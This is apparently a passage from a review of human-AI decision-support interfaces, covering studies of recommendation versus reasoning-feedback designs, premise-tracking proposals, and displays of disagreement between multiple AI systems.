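### Recommendations or help with the user's own reasoning

An AI can comment on a person's reasoning instead of giving a competing answer. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared the two approaches in a study of 21 people, most of whom had investing experience. Participants managed a simulated portfolio for a fictional, cautious 40-year-old investor, using exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single share).

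With RecommendAI, participants pressed a button to see which funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, they first wrote down a plan and their reasons. The AI then returned their text with comments in bold, for example about risks they had overlooked. ExtendAI was meant to avoid recommending particular funds. Each participant used both systems in random order, and both systems relied on GPT-4o.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
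|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 min | 17.5 min |
| Trades influenced by the AI | 45% (recommended by it) | 23% (not in the original plan) |
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred by | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, but the evidence is thin. The gain in the number of countries varied far more between participants than between the two systems, and investments became slightly more balanced across industries with RecommendAI. The researchers reported only descriptive statistics because the study was exploratory.

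Participants felt most confident with RecommendAI but were often disappointed later. Its advice may have made them overconfident. They may also have felt less responsible for the decision and blamed the AI when the decision turned out badly.

Neither system handled conflict well. Both focused their advice on spreading risk over the long term, while some participants tried to react to market news articles. They tended to ignore advice that contradicted their reading of the news. Others used ExtendAI's comments to support what they already thought, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy".

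ExtendAI helped most when people were still making up their minds. Those who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to keep it, much as the veterinary radiologists kept their provisional diagnoses. Asking people to explain their reasoning gives the AI something specific to respond to, but may also make them more committed to that reasoning.

Interfaces can also support people before they settle on an answer. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, studied this with pilots choosing an alternative airport. An AI can give continuous support by highlighting constraints at nearby airports while the pilot compares them. Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the process. Reicherts and colleagues describe a comparison in which pilots accepted continuous support better than recommendations and overrelied on it less.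 Combining the two led to faster decisions.

This seems to conflict with the radiology study, in which experts largely disregarded late advice. But the radiologists had worked without the AI until its results appeared, while the pilots had used information from their system all along. A late recommendation may be easier to evaluate if the person already knows some of the evidence behind it. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

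### Making the disputed premise the subject

The investors and their AI disagreed about which funds to buy partly because they had different aims. An interface could help by prompting them to identify which assumption the disagreement depends on. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana et al., 2026) proposes such a system, drawing on work by Weick and Klein. The paper includes predictions about the system's benefits but no user study.

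The system would keep a list of the premises behind a decision and mark each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. When new evidence contradicts a premise that the decision depends on, the system would show the user the premise, the evidence, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways to proceed. It would not present the decision as justified until the user had settled the premise or explicitly accepted the risk.

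The proposal distinguishes three types of conflict. If the conflict is about goals, the user reconsiders them. If it is about causes, the user looks for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. If it is about how much evidence is enough, the user negotiates a standard with the system.

In Jain and colleagues' example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material because he scored 85% on practice questions. But in class, the student cannot explain Newton's third law or apply it to swimming. The disputed premise is that a high practice score indicates understanding. The system would suggest that the teacher ask the student to explain the law and solve an unfamiliar problem before deciding.

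For the hip patient, the premise would be that she was sleeping normally, the contrary evidence would be her slow breathing, and the test would be to try to wake her. Testing the premise is more useful than asking whether the doctor or tool B is more reliable, because the answer points directly to what is wrong.

However, the system can only display premises that somebody has stated or that it has inferred correctly. If the doctor and the AI both assume that the drug chart is unchanged, neither will contest that assumption. Stating and updating premises also takes time, and having to record an override could discourage people from overruling the AI even when they are right. Jain and colleagues predict that people using their system would accept or override the AI inappropriately less often, and would reach equally good decisions sooner. The prediction about speed is especially uncertain because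 ExtendAI's users needed twice as long as RecommendAI's.

Researchers have tried simpler forms of structured disagreement. Reicherts and colleagues describe Deliberative AI, in which the person and the AI each state a view and then discuss the individual features on which they differ. The "Judicial" protocol presents a case for each of two answers and gives no recommendation. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi reports a test in which 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 X-rays of vertebrae, then saw one heat map supporting a fracture diagnosis and one opposing it.

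Overall, the clinicians were no less accurate after seeing the two maps than before, and the experienced ones improved. But they had also looked at each X-ray a second time, and nobody received an ordinary recommendation for comparison, so the study can't show that two opposing arguments work better than one answer. Fregosi plans to compare this with a version that takes the opposing arguments from two separate systems, because people may see a contradiction within one system as incoherence but a disagreement between two as a sign that the case is difficult.

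### Displaying a disagreement between systems

When several systems answer the same question, an interface can show every answer, summarise them, or highlight only the conflicts. Current products combine these options in different ways. For example, Microsoft says the Model Council mode in its Copilot research tool, available through an early-access programme, sends the same question to GPT and Claude. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds.

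According to Thomson Reuters, Perplexity's Model Council sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model combines their answers into one. *The Star Chamber*, a tool described on Mozilla.ai's blog, has several models review the same code and sorts their comments into points the models agree on, points they disagree on and points only one model raised.

These descriptions of what the products do are not evidence that they improve decisions. The closest evidence from users is the used-car experiment, in which seeing parts of a single AI agree made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. Users of these products may react the same way when language models agree.

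Showing each model's full report lets users compare the evidence and keep the correct parts of each one, but the reports take time to read. A summary is quicker to read, but the user depends on another model to include the important differences. If a product gives only a combined answer, the user can't tell whether all the models' answers agreed or one contained a good objection.

In code review, sorting comments by how many models made them could also lead programmers to neglect a serious bug that only one model found. The other models may have missed the bug, so their lack of comment does not necessarily contradict the finding. A programmer can often check by running a test, which gives better evidence than the number of models that made the comment.

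Showing only conflicts saves the most time, but users get no warning when systems make the same error. The face-matching experiment showed this problem with a person and an AI. Users also get no guidance on what to do about the conflicts they see.

A more informative display would show how earlier disagreements of the same kind turned out. For the two knee tools, it could read: "RBfracture flags fluid and BoneView does not. Radiologists found fluid in 24 of 29 earlier cases like this." A doctor could use this without knowing how either tool works. If past disagreements did not predict errors, as in the used-car experiment, the display should indicate that.

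This is still a proposal. The experiment with confidence labels suggests that people would act on such statements even when they were inaccurate. An organisation could produce these statements only if it had kept records of how earlier conflicts turned out.

### Designs for each kind of conflict

The evidence does not support one interface for every kind of conflict. The table lists the best-supported option for each kind, though the evidence for several is weak.

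| Conflict | Best-supported design | Evidence | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output against the user's judgement | Ask for a judgement first, then show the AI's answer if it differs | People comparing faces resolved conflicts well, but were not significantly more accurate overall | Shared errors trigger no warning, and experts may disregard late advice |
| Two or more AI systems | Show the separate answers of a small panel | Three AIs improved accuracy more than one on two of three prediction tasks | Unanimous errors persuade people, and a dissenter can make them reject a right majority |
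| One system on different runs | Show two answers side by side | Comprehension rose slightly in one experiment | The AI seems less capable, and people resist right majorities as well as wrong ones |
| Parts of one output | Put sources or other checkable facts beside the answer | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers to factual questions | Many people never open the sources |
| Two explanations of one output | Label what each explanation compares | Proposed only | Unknown, though some clinicians worried that ambiguous factors could confuse staff |
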